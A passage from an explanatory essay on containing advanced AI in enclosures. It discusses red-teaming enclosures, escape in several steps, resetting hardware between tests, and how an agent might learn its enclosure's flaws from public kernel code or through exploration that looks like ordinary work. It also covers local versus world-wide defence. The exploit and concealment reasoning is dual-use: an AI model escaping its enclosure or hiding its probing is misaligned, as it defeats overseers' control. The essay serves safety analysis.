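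Developers can also have a red team attack the enclosure. Babcock and colleagues warn that if a real AI is tested this way, the test meant to show whether it is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Carlsmith suggests a partial solution. If an escape would take five steps, the testers can try each step separately and make sure that success at one doesn't make the others possible. They could also attack a copy of the enclosure, but they don't know which details to include because they don't know which ones a superintelligence might exploit. And if the testers find no way out, they may have missed one.

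For these reasons, Carlsmith is most hopeful about restricting AI systems that are useful but not yet superintelligent. These systems could help people learn to shape the motives of stronger ones before anyone builds them. Carlsmith also thinks imperfect restrictions are worthwhile, because an agent has less reason to attempt an escape that will probably fail, especially if cooperating gets it something it wants.

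### Can the agent study its enclosure?

Pessimists tend to imagine an agent with unlimited time to look for a flaw, while those who hope to catch it assume that looking is risky for the agent. OpenAI's agents were closer to what the pessimists imagine, because they had weeks with the same proxy and could leave notes for each other. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test and prevent the AI from storing anything between tests, so that each new agent would have to start again.

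But an agent can learn a lot about an enclosure without interacting with it. The code of Linux and seL4 is public, and an agent may have read it in training or be able to recall parts of it. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has already found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a program raise its own privileges. An agent that works out an attack by reasoning alone doesn't set off any alarm until it tries the attack.

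It can't work out everything this way. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that does at least as well as any other on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. No computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues explain that even AIXI starts out uncertain and has to explore. A real agent would also have to find out how its particular enclosure differs from the standard design. Some of that exploration could be conspicuous, but some could look like ordinary work, such as running a program and timing it.

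An agent's owner therefore has some control over how much it can learn. An agent in a frequently reset enclosure with few openings has less to study than one that works as a permanent office assistant. Keeping the design secret helps less, because a very able agent might guess it. It is safer to design for an attacker that has all the code and documentation, as the red team that attacked the helicopter did.

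### One enclosure or the whole world

Pessimists and optimists are also often thinking of defending different things. AIvan is already free to attack Alice and Bob from outside, and Mossad has staff, money and drones. An agent in an enclosure starts with none of these advantages and has only what its owner lets through. The Mossad comparison therefore fits an agent that has escaped much better than one still inside.

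Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's local environment, such as the computers of the company that runs it, from the rest of the world, and is more interested in supervision within the local environment because it has fewer variables to control. A company can choose its kernel, remove unnecessary connections and switch the machine off, but nobody has that kind of control over every power station, bank and laboratory that a free superintelligence might attack.

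Defending one enclosure is therefore a much smaller job, but it also achieves less. If the enclosure holds, it protects the world from the agent inside it, but not from an equally able agent that another company runs without an enclosure.
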